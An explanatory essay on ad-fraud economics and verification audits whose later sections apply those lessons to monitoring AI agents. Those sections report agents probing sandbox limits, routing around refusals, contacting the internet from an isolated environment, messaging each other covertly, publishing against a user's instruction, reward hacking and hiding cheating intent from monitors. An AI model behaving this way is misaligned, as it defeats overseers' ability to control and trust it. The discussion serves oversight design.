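Suppose a furniture shop spends $100,000 on 10 million ads, or $10 per thousand. Out of each $10, its agency keeps 70 cents, the buying platform $1, the verification firm 10 cents and the selling platform $1.20, which leaves $7 for the publisher. Bots load 200,000 of the ads, all on a quiz site whose owner runs the bots. That is $2,000 of the shop's money, and where it ends up depends on whether anyone finds the bots, and when:

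| Party | Nobody finds the bots | A filter stops the bids, and the $2,000 buys ads that people see | The verification firm finds them later, and everyone repays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furniture shop | Loses $2,000 | Loses nothing | Loses staff time |
| Agency | Earns $140 | Earns $140 | Earns nothing |
| Buying platform | Earns $200 | Earns $200 | Earns nothing |
| Verification firm | Earns $20 | Earns $20 | Earns nothing |
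| Selling platform | Earns $240 | Earns nothing, unless it also sells the replacement ads | Earns nothing |
| Quiz site | Earns $1,400, less the cost of the bots | Loses the cost of the bots | Loses the cost of the bots |

The agency, the buying platform and the verification firm earn as much from an ad shown to a person as from one shown to a bot, so they have less reason to overlook bots than it first appears. But when there isn't enough genuine ad space at the shop's price, bots help the agency and the platform spend the whole budget by the end of the month. Bots also lower the average price, which can earn the agency a bonus.

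Late discovery is worse for these companies because they have to give back fees they have already counted. The selling platform has the most at risk. If the quiz site's owner has closed his account and the platform repays the $1,640 it received, it loses $1,400 of its own money.

*DoubleVerify halts earnings calls until its $13.60 Nielsen sale closes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that DoubleVerify charges most advertisers a fixed fee per thousand impressions. The company says it doesn't bill for invalid impressions. On those terms, a verification firm is paid for an ad delivered to a bot only if it mistakes the bot for a person. But only $20 is at stake here, and by missing bots the firm would risk losing a client worth $1,000.

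### Why missing a bot can pay

Gordon and colleagues conclude that small advertisers have to trust partners who earn money whenever they fail to detect fraud. The researchers rely partly on a model of pay-per-click search ads that one of them, Kenneth Wilbur, helped build a decade earlier. In *Click Fraud*, Wilbur and Zhu (2009) looked for conditions under which a search engine gains by letting some fake clicks through.

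Suppose a real click is worth $1 to several competing advertisers, and 20 of every 100 clicks are fake. If the advertisers all know this, they bid 80 cents. The search engine sells 100 clicks for $80, which is what it would have earned from 80 real clicks at $1.

In practice nobody knows what share of clicks is fake. According to *Click Fraud*, the search engine loses money from this uncertainty where competition is strong, because advertisers cut their budgets in case the fraud is worse than they think. Where competition is weak, it may gain. For example, a lone bidder might buy 100 clicks at a minimum price of 50 cents each, 20 of them fake. The fake clicks bring the search engine an extra $10, and the advertiser keeps buying because it still pays only $50 for clicks worth $80.

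Gordon and colleagues mention only that revenue may rise, so their summary makes the incentive look more general than it is in the model.

Honest publishers also lose money when advertisers expect fraud. If advertisers assume that bots load 20% of the ads on every unfamiliar website, they will bid 20% less on all of those sites. A site with no bots might then get $5.60 per thousand ads instead of $7.

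Small advertisers are also worse off because pursuing a refund can cost them more than they recover. Suppose it takes $5,000 of staff and legal time to check a campaign's records and pursue a refund, bots load 2% of the ads, and half of all claims succeed. A claim is then worthwhile only if the campaign cost more than $500,000. The furniture shop would spend $5,000 to recover $1,000 on average.

### Reputation, refunds and competition

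A platform that sells bot traffic should lose customers, but only if they find out. Gordon and colleagues point out that competent fraud is, by definition, unlikely to be detected. The people best placed to find it may prefer not to. Many advertisers ask their agency to evaluate its own work, and if the agency reports a lot of fraud, the client may cut the budget and with it the agency's commission. Verification firms, by contrast, are tempted to report too much fraud.

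Advertisers provide most of DoubleVerify's income. Rijo reports that 57% of its $205.6 million in revenue in the third quarter of 2026 came from checks before advertisers bought ads, and 34% from measuring ads afterwards. Platforms and publishers checking their own ad space paid the other 9%. On these figures, the firm should want to please buyers. But it also needs the platforms' cooperation, because it can't check ads on a platform that blocks its code. HUMAN, by contrast, sells its filter to the platforms.

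Another drawback of charging by volume is that a firm earns more when its clients buy more ads, good or bad. In August 2026 FouAnalytics, a rival firm, offered unlimited verification for a flat $2 million a year. At 10 cents per thousand, that pays for checking 20 billion ads, so the flat fee would suit only the largest advertisers.

Greed doesn't explain every bot that verification firms miss. Some brands told Adalytics that their ads had reached a crawler run by the verification firm they were paying millions of dollars to keep bots away. The firm must have known its own crawler, and the fees on those ads would have been trivial. More likely, the firm lost so little from the mistake that nobody there had a strong reason to look for it.

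Refunds should make such mistakes expensive, but some advertisers have had trouble getting money back even after a platform found the fraud. Gordon and colleagues cite internal Google messages from a 2017 lawsuit indicating that Google had taken money back from fraudulent publishers but had no system for returning it to advertisers. Google's contracts didn't require refunds. In the furniture shop's case, a platform that did this would recover $1,400 from the quiz site and keep it, so it would earn more by catching the bots late than by blocking them. Google now credits advertisers when it finds invalid activity on search ads after sending an invoice.

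Competition has worked to some extent by pushing platforms to buy filters. In 2017 The Trade Desk promised to have White Ops, now HUMAN, scan every impression it bid on. Kargo, a selling platform, later advertised an invalid-traffic rate below 0.3% after installing the same company's filter. Google and more than a dozen other platforms have also announced or described partnerships with HUMAN. But buyers can't easily tell from such rates whose filter works best, and competitors that all use one company's predictions will tend to miss the same bots.

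### What the Media Rating Council's auditors examine

*Click Fraud* recommends outside audits. The Media Rating Council's audits are voluntary, and no law requires them, according to testimony published by the House Oversight Committee (2012). A company that wants accreditation must undergo and pay for an annual audit, according to the Council's *Audit and Accreditation Process*. PPC Land's *Media Rating Council* puts the cost for large operations in the hundreds of thousands of dollars, and Adalytics says it could reach millions.

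An accounting firm examines how the company collects and processes data, controls its computer systems, brings on new clients, filters invalid traffic, and describes its methods to customers. A material change in method triggers a new review.

A checker that pays its own auditor has the same conflict of interest that the audit is meant to control. The Media Rating Council (MRC) reduces the problem by keeping the accreditation decision for itself. Its *Accreditation Representation Policy* (2024) tells companies to describe the auditor as a firm "engaged by the MRC", and its *Engagement of Independent CPAs* (2008) gives the final decision to the MRC's board. Members vote on each application, and companies that only supply measurement can't be members, according to Barrett Media's *What Is the Media Rating Council, and Why Does it Exist?*.

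The Council also suspended accreditation of Nielsen's television ratings in 2021, after its audits confirmed that Nielsen was counting too few viewers, as S&P Global reported. The trade group that had pushed for an audit represented the television companies' ad sales departments, and it thought the error could cost them hundreds of millions of dollars a year. When a verification firm counts bots as people, sellers have no such reason to complain, and most advertisers lose too little individually to organise a campaign about it.

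The audit reports are confidential to the audited company, the accountants and the Council's members. Advertisers outside the Council can learn which products are accredited and read each company's description of its methods, but they can't find out from the audits which of two accredited firms missed more bots.

### What the anti-fraud seal covers

TAG, the ad industry's anti-fraud body, certifies whole companies, while the Council accredits particular products. According to PPC Land's *Trustworthy Accountability Group*, TAG's Certified Against Fraud seal requires a company to filter all the transactions it earns money from for both general and sophisticated invalid traffic. The company must also appoint a compliance officer from outside the operations under review and conduct an internal review every quarter.

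The 100% is the share of transactions the company checks, so the company could miss half the bots and still meet the rule, provided its method followed a recognised standard. The Council's standard, one of the two TAG accepts, lets a company remove invalid impressions after the ads have run. A company can therefore hold the seal and still show ads to bots it has recognised.

Companies can get a seal in two ways. In self-attestation, the compliance officer and an executive declare that the company follows the rules. In independent validation, an outside auditor checks. In March, TAG (2026) announced 307 seals for 196 companies. Outside auditors validated 74% of the seals, up from 69% in 2024 (TAG, 2024). The other 26%, about 80 seals, were self-attested.

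These percentages cover all four of TAG's programmes, including those for malicious ads and unsuitable content, so the figure for the fraud seal alone may differ. TAG requires an audit from companies seeking certification in Europe, the UK or China, or worldwide, so the 74% partly reflects where companies do business. Advertisers can check TAG's public registry to see whether a particular seal was audited.

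TAG has evidence that its members carry less invalid traffic. It defines a certified channel as a sale in which at least three of the companies involved hold its fraud seal. In the US, the 2024 rate of invalid traffic was 0.79% in certified channels and 1.19% in others, according to TAG (2025). In Europe, the rates were 0.67% and 1.76%. At $5 per thousand ads, the US difference saves an advertiser $20 on every million ads. Some of the difference may not be due to the seal, since careful companies are more likely to apply for one. The rates also include only the bots that were detected.

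TAG and three other trade bodies have published a much larger estimate, that the industry's anti-fraud efforts saved US advertisers $10.8 billion in 2023. They compared actual losses with the $11.78 billion that advertisers would have lost if 9.96% of traffic had been invalid, their estimate of the rate without filtering. Those figures imply total spending of about $118 billion. If all of that spending had moved from certified to uncertified channels at the 2024 rates, the extra loss would have been about $470 million. The larger estimate uses no filtering as its baseline, but uncertified companies use filters too. The smaller figure is therefore closer to what an advertiser gains by insisting on the seal, though it assumes the seal caused the whole difference in rates.

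TAG can bar companies that break its rules from certification for six months to five years. TAG (2026) reports that its investigations in 2025 found no violations. Adalytics published its report on ads served to declared bots that same year, but serving those ads didn't break the rules if the companies later removed them from the count. An advertiser who thought TAG's seal meant its ads wouldn't reach known bots would have been mistaken.

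### New owners and new customers

Nielsen completed its $2.15 billion purchase of DoubleVerify on 30 November 2026 (Kurz, 2026, *Nielsen Closes Deal to Buy DoubleVerify*). Nielsen measures television and online audiences, and its customers include the companies that sell those audiences to advertisers. When DoubleVerify finds faults in ad space, the seller may now be a customer of its owner. The companies say that DoubleVerify will operate independently, but it is too early to judge whether it does.

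DoubleVerify's chief executive, Mark Zagorski, said the combined company would spare buyers and sellers from having to reconcile data from several suppliers. That would save a lot of work, but PwC found the missing 15% in the British study by reconciling separate companies' records. An advertiser using Nielsen to count its audience and DoubleVerify to check it might want a third firm to measure a sample.

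The sale also reduces what outsiders can learn about DoubleVerify. As a public company, it had to report how much of its revenue came from advertisers and how much from platforms and publishers. Rijo expects it to stop publishing its accounts after the sale.

In September 2026 Adalytics agreed to analyse trading data for BidSwitch, an exchange owned by the ad company Criteo, according to *BidSwitch opens Adalytics bidstream audits to supply partners at no cost* (Rijo, 2026). Selling platforms that trade through BidSwitch can request the analysis for free. Adalytics looks for suspicious activity, BidSwitch reviews the findings, and the platforms then receive recommendations.

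This gives Adalytics access to trading data it could never collect with a browser. But BidSwitch, which earns money by passing on the ad space, decides which findings reach a supplier and in what form. Suppliers also have to volunteer, and one that knowingly sells bot traffic won't. The scheme is therefore more likely to help honest platforms find bad publishers than to expose bad platforms. BidSwitch hasn't said what the analysis will measure or when it will start.

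Advertisers may do best with both outside and in-house checkers. Gordon and colleagues cite a study by Edelman and Brandi of companies that pay websites a commission for sending them customers. Outside specialists were better at punishing clear rule violations, and the companies' own marketing staff were better at punishing borderline ones. If ad auctions work the same way, a verification firm should catch declared crawlers, and the advertiser's own staff should decide whether a slideshow with 200 ads is acceptable.

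### Making the companies that could stop a bot pay for it

An exchange and a buying platform can both refuse a bot that identifies itself. OpenRTB's guidelines recommend that both do so, but neither has to, and each can leave the job to the other. If one of them had to bear the loss, it would have a stronger reason to act.

Advertisers can try to arrange this by contract, using standard industry wording. Suppose the furniture shop contracts to pay only for impressions its verification firm counts as valid. If the firm catches 60% of the 200,000 bot impressions, the shop keeps $1,200 and loses $800. The selling platform then has a reason to vet the quiz site before accepting it, or at least to hold back the owner's money until the deadline for corrections has passed. But the owner has even more reason to fool the verification firm.

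A contract that only promises a low average does much less. TAG says invalid traffic in certified channels is now predictable enough to write into contracts. But suppose the seller guarantees a rate below 1%, the true rate is 2%, and the verification firm catches 40% of the bots in the shop's traffic. The firm then reports 0.8%, and the seller owes nothing.

Some US senators have written to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) asking it to investigate "willful blindness to fraudulent activity in the online ad market", according to Adalytics's report on bots. The letters can't compel the agency to act. The FTC's 2026 lawsuit against Amazon is about hidden surcharges on search ads, so it isn't evidence that the letters worked.

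Investors have sued as well. The Stanford Securities Class Action Clearinghouse lists a case filed in May 2025 against DoubleVerify and two of its officers, still ongoing that July. Most of the complaint concerns the company's difficulty selling its services on closed platforms such as Meta's and Amazon's, but it also alleges that DoubleVerify systematically overbilled customers for ads served to declared bots. Any money the investors win will go to shareholders, not to the advertisers who allegedly overpaid. The case could still make executives more careful, although DoubleVerify's own suit against Adalytics may make outsiders more cautious about publishing tests.

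Pressure from large buyers has had clearer effects. Procter & Gamble began requiring TAG certification in 2017, which PPC Land credits with spreading the seals across the industry. By June 2026 Procter & Gamble only encouraged it. That month the trade magazine Adweek reported that Google and The Trade Desk had let their seals lapse and didn't plan to renew them, because they thought the Media Rating Council's audits covered much of the same ground. TAG's chief executive, Mike Zaneis, agreed with Google's assessment. The number of certified companies had already fallen from 207 to 196 that year. These numbers are good evidence of whether companies wanted the seal, but they don't measure how many bots the companies let through.

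Publicis also had some power over The Trade Desk. When the two settled their audit dispute in June, Publicis put the platform back on its recommended list, according to Digiday's *The shifting tides behind Publicis and The Trade Desk’s détente* (2026). In a brief statement, the companies said they were moving forward, which isn't enough to tell whether the platform changed its fees or its records.

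The spread of ads.txt is easier to confirm because the files are public. TAG made the file a condition of its fraud seal for publishers in January 2018, but researchers can't separate TAG's influence from that of Google's ads.txt filters. The *Financial Times*'s test purchases are more direct evidence that exchanges changed their behaviour.

A large agency could test refund clauses in a similar way, by adding the clause to its contracts with a random half of its selling platforms. It would also switch off its own filter for a sample of purchases. If the clause works, the platforms that have to repay should send the agency fewer bots than the others.

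## What carries over to the oversight of AI agents

An AI agent asked to fix a fault in a company's software may work for hours, reading files, running programs and changing code. Its developer has to decide which steps to allow, which to check beforehand and which to look at later. Ad buyers have long made similar decisions about impressions, but some of their experience is misleading here because an agent differs from a bot.

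### How developers watch their agents

Coding agents usually work in a sandbox, a closed environment that limits the files, tools and networks they can reach. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, used to ask the user each time it needed to act outside its sandbox, unless the user had turned the questions off. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes a second AI agent that, since April 2026, can answer in the user's place. With this reviewer, Codex stops to ask a person about 200 times less often. The reviewer approves around 99% of the requests it receives, and Codex often finds a safer route after a refusal.

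Monitors are programs that check what an agent does over a whole session. In March 2026, OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents reviewed each session after it had ended and sent suspicious ones to people, according to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026). Like post-serve detection, this could find a problem but not prevent it.

OpenAI has since moved the check earlier. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods that kept trying when its sandbox blocked it, whereas earlier models had given up. OpenAI withdrew staff access to the model, then restored limited access after adding a monitor that can pause a session and ask the user to review it.

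OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) describes a more elaborate system. Detectors read the model's internal activity as it produces each token, which is a word or part of one, and pass anything suspicious to AI investigators that use more computing power. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes. After the most serious alerts, it expects them to pause the work unless they can rule out a problem within another 30 minutes. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored, whereas the furniture shop in the earlier example paid its verification firm 1% of its ad budget.

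The last resort is a halt order. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes the company's safeguards from training to public release. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document, a central control system can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The system acts on the computers that run the model, so researchers don't have to build a stop function into each experiment. If the control system breaks down, the output also stops.

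Being able to stop a system quickly helps only once somebody has decided to stop it. On 20 September an OpenAI agent in training sent questions to an outside chatbot from an environment that should have had no internet connection. The monitor detected this within 15 minutes and a person began looking into it three minutes later, but the job ran for another two and a half hours. OpenAI now stops a job automatically if the monitor detects that a model has reached the internet.

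Rein and Kaufman (2026) report in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* that outside testers found gaps in the company's monitoring as it stood in July.

People can't oversee AI agents by reading everything they do. OpenAI set 10,000 agents to work together on a mathematical problem. If each agent took one step a minute, day and night, and a reader spent ten seconds on each step, keeping up would take 5,000 people working eight hours a day.

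### Research on scalable oversight

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Amodei, Olah and colleagues, calls this problem scalable oversight. The paper describes a cleaning robot whose owner has time for a thorough inspection only now and then. The rest of the time, the robot has to learn from signals that are easier to collect, such as whether the owner sees any dirt on coming home. A robot trained on that signal could learn to hide the dirt, much as sellers learned to put worthless ads on screen for one second.

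In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Bowman, Hyun and colleagues proposed a way to measure progress in overseeing AI. They chose questions that specialists can answer but that ordinary people and the AI model of the time often got wrong. People who could discuss the questions with the model did better than the model or people working alone. The result was encouraging, but the model wasn't trying to mislead anyone.

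Engels, Baek and colleagues studied that harder case in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), using games in which a weaker model oversees a stronger one. They rated the models on a chess-style scale, where a player rated 400 points higher wins about ten games in eleven. They then calculated how often a chain of overseers, each checking a somewhat stronger model, would succeed across a 400-point gap. The calculated success rate was 52% in a debating game and 10% when the task was to find a weakness that the stronger model had hidden in a program. These games are much simpler than a real developer's monitoring, so the percentages don't transfer, but the large difference between tasks probably does.

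Developers have also found that people bypass a check that is slow or raises too many false alarms. OpenAI therefore let an AI reviewer of its programmers' code miss some faults in return for fewer false alarms. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 changes contain a serious fault. A reviewer that catches 90% of the faults and wrongly flags 5% of good changes raises about 58 alarms, of which nine are right. One that catches 70% and wrongly flags 0.5% raises about 12, of which seven are right. If the programmers stop reading the first reviewer's alarms, it catches nothing. Buying platforms had the same reason to ignore errors in ads.txt files, since most good sites had them too.

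### Warnings that nobody has to act on

In the ad market, a buying platform could show an ad to a bot that a verification firm had correctly labelled, and AI agents can similarly fail to act on known problems. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) compared teams of agents with single agents on software and consulting tasks. The teams behaved worse, and much of the difference came from diffusion of responsibility, as agents in teams checked less and more often ignored a problem or passed it on. Naming one agent as safety lead helped, as did having a coordinator publish a safety specification, but group chats and mutual criticism did not reliably help.

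The ad companies also earned fees, which might explain their inaction. The agents in the study earned no commission, so it seems that dividing the work can be enough to produce the gap. This part of the comparison therefore holds up well, and even in advertising, refund clauses might not solve the whole problem.

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has clearer rules about who decides. According to OpenAI, if the reviewing agent refuses a step, the user can approve that exact step for one more try. The request still goes back to the reviewer, which can refuse again if company policy doesn't let users override it. If the reviewer doesn't answer in time, Codex reports that separately from a refusal. The Media Rating Council similarly has verification firms use the label "unknown" for impressions they couldn't judge.

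### Known cases and clean scores

Like a campaign's reported rate of invalid traffic, the 99% approval rate doesn't show how much the reviewing agent misses. If the agent refuses 1% of requests, perhaps 1% are dangerous and it catches them all, or perhaps 3% are dangerous and it catches a third. Testers can tell which is true only by using requests they already know to be safe or dangerous.

Developers do run such tests. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists recorded incidents and simulated attacks among them. Before restoring limited access to its long-running model, OpenAI replayed a small set of tasks on which the model had misbehaved, with the new monitor switched on. The monitor caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything the monitor missed to be low in severity.

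Unlike Dhar's purchased botnet traffic, OpenAI's replays were limited to incidents that somebody had noticed, so they leave out whatever escaped both the old monitor and the staff. Simulated attacks help to fill this gap, as long as the people who write them think of things that the monitor's designers did not.

Good scores have become less reliable in the ad market because sellers designed pages to achieve them. An AI agent's scores can become unreliable without anyone intending it. In training, a model is rewarded for results that a grader approves, and it may find ways to satisfy the grader without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. The model can also behave differently if it recognises a test. A fraudster's bots usually can't tell a careful investigator's website from any other, but an AI agent reads and reasons about its task, so it may notice that it is being tested.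 OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists awareness of being tested as an issue for fixed tests, and describes monitoring and adversarial audits alongside them.

### Records that the agent did not write

Like the site name in a bid request, an agent's report of what it did may well be true, but it comes from the party being checked. Logs kept by the computers the agent used, or by the system it communicated with, are better evidence. If an agent reports that it ran all the tests on a program, someone can check that against the records of the machine that runs the tests.

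Users are another outside source of evidence. OpenAI has had AI models read real conversations for signs that the answer failed the user, including reactions the user may not have meant as complaints. This method can find failures that no tester thought of. It works less well when a wrong answer pleases the user, a problem similar to the one advertisers had with clicks.

The monitors themselves often lack independence. monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) point out in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* that developers often build them from their own internal models. Two models from one developer may share blind spots, just as two verification firms that rely on the same list miss the same bots. monika_j and Hobbhahn want independent evaluators to work inside the developer and test its claims, including whether the monitors cover every internal use, would detect an agent operating outside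 the developer's control, and are trustworthy.

Outside reviewers don't always get that much access. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on an internal risk report that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in August 2026. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review. It did neither, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions, but readers have to rely on the company for the underlying facts. The reviewers expect different terms in future. The Media Rating Council's audits give the audited company less power, since the Council's board decides on accreditation, but outsiders can't read those audit reports.

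Developers also choose which failures to publish. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published in September, came with six reports of unexpected or worrying behaviour. According to 日本時事新聞, any employee can nominate an incident for publication, and an internal safety group settles disagreements. An incident that both the monitors and the staff missed would never reach that group.

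### Watching from the inside

A verification firm knows little about the people running a botnet except that they want money. It can only use what its script can read in a browser those people control, and 3ve's operators blocked the script. An AI developer owns the computers its agents train on and has the whole model, so its detectors can read the model's internal activity without relying on the model's own reports.

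The developer can often read the agent's reasoning as well, whereas bot operators don't share their plans with ad verification firms. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI treats a model that writes out its intention to cheat as easier to monitor than one that doesn't, and it tests for this before release.

The developer can also rerun a task as many times as it likes. If an agent does something dangerous once in 1,000 attempts, 3,000 attempts give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The developer also tests the model it will use, whereas a tester who sends 300 bots to a website learns about those bots, and the fraudster may have better ones. Some caution is still necessary, because OpenAI found that it couldn't reconstruct past conditions perfectly and that the model didn't always repeat its earlier misbehaviour.

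The largest advantage that overseers of AI agents have over ad-fraud investigators is that they can retrain the agent. Google and White Ops could only make fraud less profitable for 3ve's operators or help the police arrest them. OpenAI found that its long-running model was losing instructions during long sessions, trained it to retain them, and reports that it then followed them for longer.

An AI agent can have access that no botnet operator had. Once OpenAI moves a model from research to everyday use by its staff, the model can reach the internet and the company's internal messages and source code. OpenAI also expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models, whereas in the ad market it would have been very odd to let a suspected bot help maintain the fraud filter.

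### When nobody can give a refund

The Media Rating Council's preference for removing bad impressions afterwards makes sense because an impression costs a fraction of a cent, which can be refunded. Many of an agent's actions are harder to reverse. OpenAI's long-running model once published a result on a public website after its user had told it to report only inside the company. The company quickly withdrew the post, but other people had already read it and used the idea in their own work. That idea was useful, but another disclosure could do harm.

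Suppose a step has a probability *p* of being harmful. Letting it through costs *L* if it is harmful, after any refund or repair, and stopping it costs *c* if it is harmless. Stopping is cheaper on average when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*c*, which means when

*p* > *c* / (*L* + *c*)

| Step | *L* | *c* | Stop it if the chance of harm is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy an ad at $5 per thousand, with a certain refund | $0 | $0.005 | 100%, so never |
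| Buy the same ad with no refund | $0.005 | $0.005 | 50% |
| Delete a customer database that has no backup | $100,000 | $5 | 0.005% |
| Delete the same database when restoring it costs $500 | $500 | $5 | 1% |

No reviewer, human or AI, can reliably tell a one in 20,000 chance from one in 2,000, so the sensible rule for the database without a backup is to stop and ask every time. Making a backup first brings the decision much closer to those the ad market can handle. For some steps, such as sending an email to a customer, a backup isn't possible.

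The calculation also shows why the ad market's accuracy figures are a poor guide to overseeing AI agents. An advertiser loses very little money when a filter misses 10% of bots, but a company could lose its records within a week if a reviewer misses 10% of dangerous deletions.

### What a refusal teaches an agent

The Council discourages blocking partly because a bot operator can compare refusals and work out what gave him away. Whether an agent can do the same depends on what happens to the refusals afterwards.

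After a check refuses a request, an agent can try something else in the same session. This is often desirable, as when Codex finds a safer route. But OpenAI's long-running model also responded to a refusal by looking for a way around the check, in steps that each seemed acceptable alone. Suppose a check wrongly approves 5% of the different ways to do a forbidden thing. An agent that tries 50 of them has a 92% chance of getting at least one approved, since 1 − 0.95⁵⁰ is about 0.92. If the session pauses after three refusals, the chance falls to 14%. This is a good argument for monitors that look at the whole session and can stop it.

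An agent normally keeps nothing after a session ends unless it or its user has saved notes, so a fresh copy, unlike a botnet operator, does not remember last month's refusals. Copies can still pass information to one another. In July, OpenAI's agents left messages for each other through a shared internal service, although the company had meant to keep them apart.

When a refusal is used in training, it changes the model permanently. For *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues had one model read another's reasoning during training and penalised the second model whenever its reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. The second model often went on cheating but learned not to write down that it meant to. OpenAI's account of its monitoring has a section on how to avoid giving agents a reason to hide or evade.

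A developer could produce the same effect without using the monitor in training. Suppose it trains ten versions of a model and releases the one that set off the fewest alarms. That version may misbehave least, or its misbehaviour may be the hardest for the monitor to detect. Bot resellers who kept adjusting their traffic until the dashboard looked clean made much the same kind of selection, but deliberately.

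The Council's worry applies to agents mainly where refusals feed back into training or model selection. When an agent is doing a real task, blocking a step reveals little about how the monitor works if the session pauses soon afterwards, and allowing the step just to keep that secret would usually be a mistake.

### AI agents that buy ads

The Media Rating Council's audits have found AI agents being used in ad campaign set-up, auctions and reporting, according to its *MRC Guidance on Existing Standards for AI Use in Media Measurement* (July 2026).

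A language model that needs several seconds to answer can't bid in an auction that closes in a fifth of a second. An agent built on one would more naturally set the terms for the bidding software, such as the budget, the list of sites and the highest price. It would then make few decisions, but each would affect many auctions. If the furniture shop's agent raises the maximum price from $10 to $12 per thousand, the shop could pay up to $20,000 more for its 10 million ads. A person could review 20 such changes a day before they took effect, but nobody could review every auction. The shop also can't lose more than its budget and can claim back some of the money, so ad buying is one of the safer places to let an agent act alone.

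What the agent buys depends largely on the shop's instructions, and neither of the two examples here mentions selling furniture. If the shop asks for ad space with little invalid traffic and high viewability, the agent will drift towards AI slop, which scored better than the clean supply on both measures in TAG's analysis. If the shop asks for the lowest cost per ad that passes the quality tests, the agent will probably avoid slop, which cost 15% more per qualifying ad, until the slop sites cut their prices.

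The Council also lists algorithmic collusion among the risks it means to cover. Suppose two agents bid for the same ad space, and the winner pays its own bid. The space is worth $10 per thousand impressions to each agent's advertiser. If the agents compete hard, the price approaches $10 and neither advertiser gains much. If both bid $4, each wins half the time and gains $3 on average per thousand offered. An agent that bids $4.01 wins everything and gains $5.99, but only until the other responds by bidding close to $10. Agents that remember past rounds could learn, without exchanging a message, that outbidding each other is less profitable in the long run. The publisher would then earn less than half of what its space was worth, and checks for ad fraud would find nothing because the visitors would be real, the sites correctly named and the payment records in agreement.

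The Council's list also includes familiar problems. A seller may operate the agent that buys for the advertiser, which creates the same conflict of interest as the surcharge the FTC accuses Amazon of adding to its own auctions. Cheats may feed an agent false data so that it learns to favour their sites. New systems have a "cold start" problem because they have no results to learn from. The Council also wants to settle when an ad counts if an agent loaded the page for a person, the same question shopping assistants raise for bot detectors.

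For now the Council applies its existing standards, some of which date from 2011, through nine principles that include explainability, security and accountability. It suggests that customers ask their measurement firms what they treat as "truth" when they build a model. This matters for bot detectors because, if a firm trains a new detector on the old one's labels, every bot that the old detector misclassified as human becomes an example of human behaviour.

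The guidance gives customers questions to ask but sets no error rate that an AI system must meet. The Council is writing new AI standards and expects to finish them in stages by early 2027. Until then, an advertiser that lets an agent spend its money can find out whether an accredited firm measured the ads, but the Council has no specific standard for the agent that chose them.

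## Working out a checking plan for a group of AI agents

Suppose a software company runs several thousand AI agents that change its code, manage its servers and answer customers' emails. Together they take 1 million actions a day, of which 100 are harmful, such as deleting the wrong records or sending one customer's data to another. Ten employees check the agents' work. At 12 minutes per action, each can review 40 actions a day, for a total of 400. The company also has a monitor, an AI model that reads every action, catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

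All these numbers are assumptions. A real company would know how many actions its agents take and how many its staff can review, but could only estimate the other three.

### Step 1: flag everything

The simplest plan is to send every flag to a person. The monitor flags 95 harmful actions and 9,999 harmless ones, so under 1% of its 10,094 flags are right. Staff who review 400 flags at random find about four harmful actions. Reviewing every flag would take about 250 people. Bot filters also produce mostly false flags on sites with few bots.

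Reviewers who rarely see a real problem also stop looking for one. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 97% of its permission requests. Anthropic also hired 1,053 testers and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

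Anthropic was arguing for the automated check, and the testers were working on a practice project where a mistake had no consequences for them. People may be more careful with their own company's records. But the practice project doesn't explain why testers got worse as the session went on.

The approval rate won't show whether reviewers have stopped reading. When 99% of flags are false, careful and careless reviewers both approve about 99% of them. The time spent on each flag is a better warning. If it falls from 12 minutes to one while the flags stay equally difficult, the company probably has fewer real reviews than it thinks.

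### Step 2: hold the actions that nobody can undo

Suppose 5,000 of the day's actions are irreversible, such as sending an email or deleting data that has no backup, and 20 of these are harmful. The monitor flags 19 of the 20, plus about 50 of the 4,980 harmless ones. That makes 69 flags, and more than a quarter of them are correct. Staff can review all 69, about seven each, before the actions go ahead.

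Fixed rules should decide which actions count as irreversible, because an agent that misjudges an action may also misjudge whether anyone can undo it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar arrangement. Claude Code can read files and edit project files without a check, since saved versions make the edits easy to reverse. Shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project go to an automated check unless the user has already allowed them under a narrow rule.

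Reviewers also need to see the user's original request alongside the exact command. In one incident at Anthropic, a user asked an agent to cancel "my job". The agent searched the shared computers, chose the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Someone who saw only the deletion command would have had no reason to object. Anthropic's automated check has trouble with such cases too. In most of its mistakes that the company examined, it detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as approved by the user.

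The agents work all night, so about three flagged actions an hour will need an answer while a day shift is asleep. If nobody answers, the action should stay on hold while the agent does something else. Long queues are a warning, because staff under pressure to clear them will approve too quickly. Another warning is finding out later that an agent took a harmful, irreversible action that wasn't on the list.

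Even when this step works, the monitor misses one harmful irreversible action a day, or 365 a year. A person should therefore review every request to take the most dangerous kinds of action, such as deleting a whole customer database, whether or not the monitor flags it.

### Step 3: review the rest afterwards

The other 995,000 actions include 80 harmful ones that staff can undo if they find them in time. The monitor flags 76 of these and 9,949 harmless ones. Staff have 331 reviews left and would find two or three harmful actions a day if they picked flags at random.

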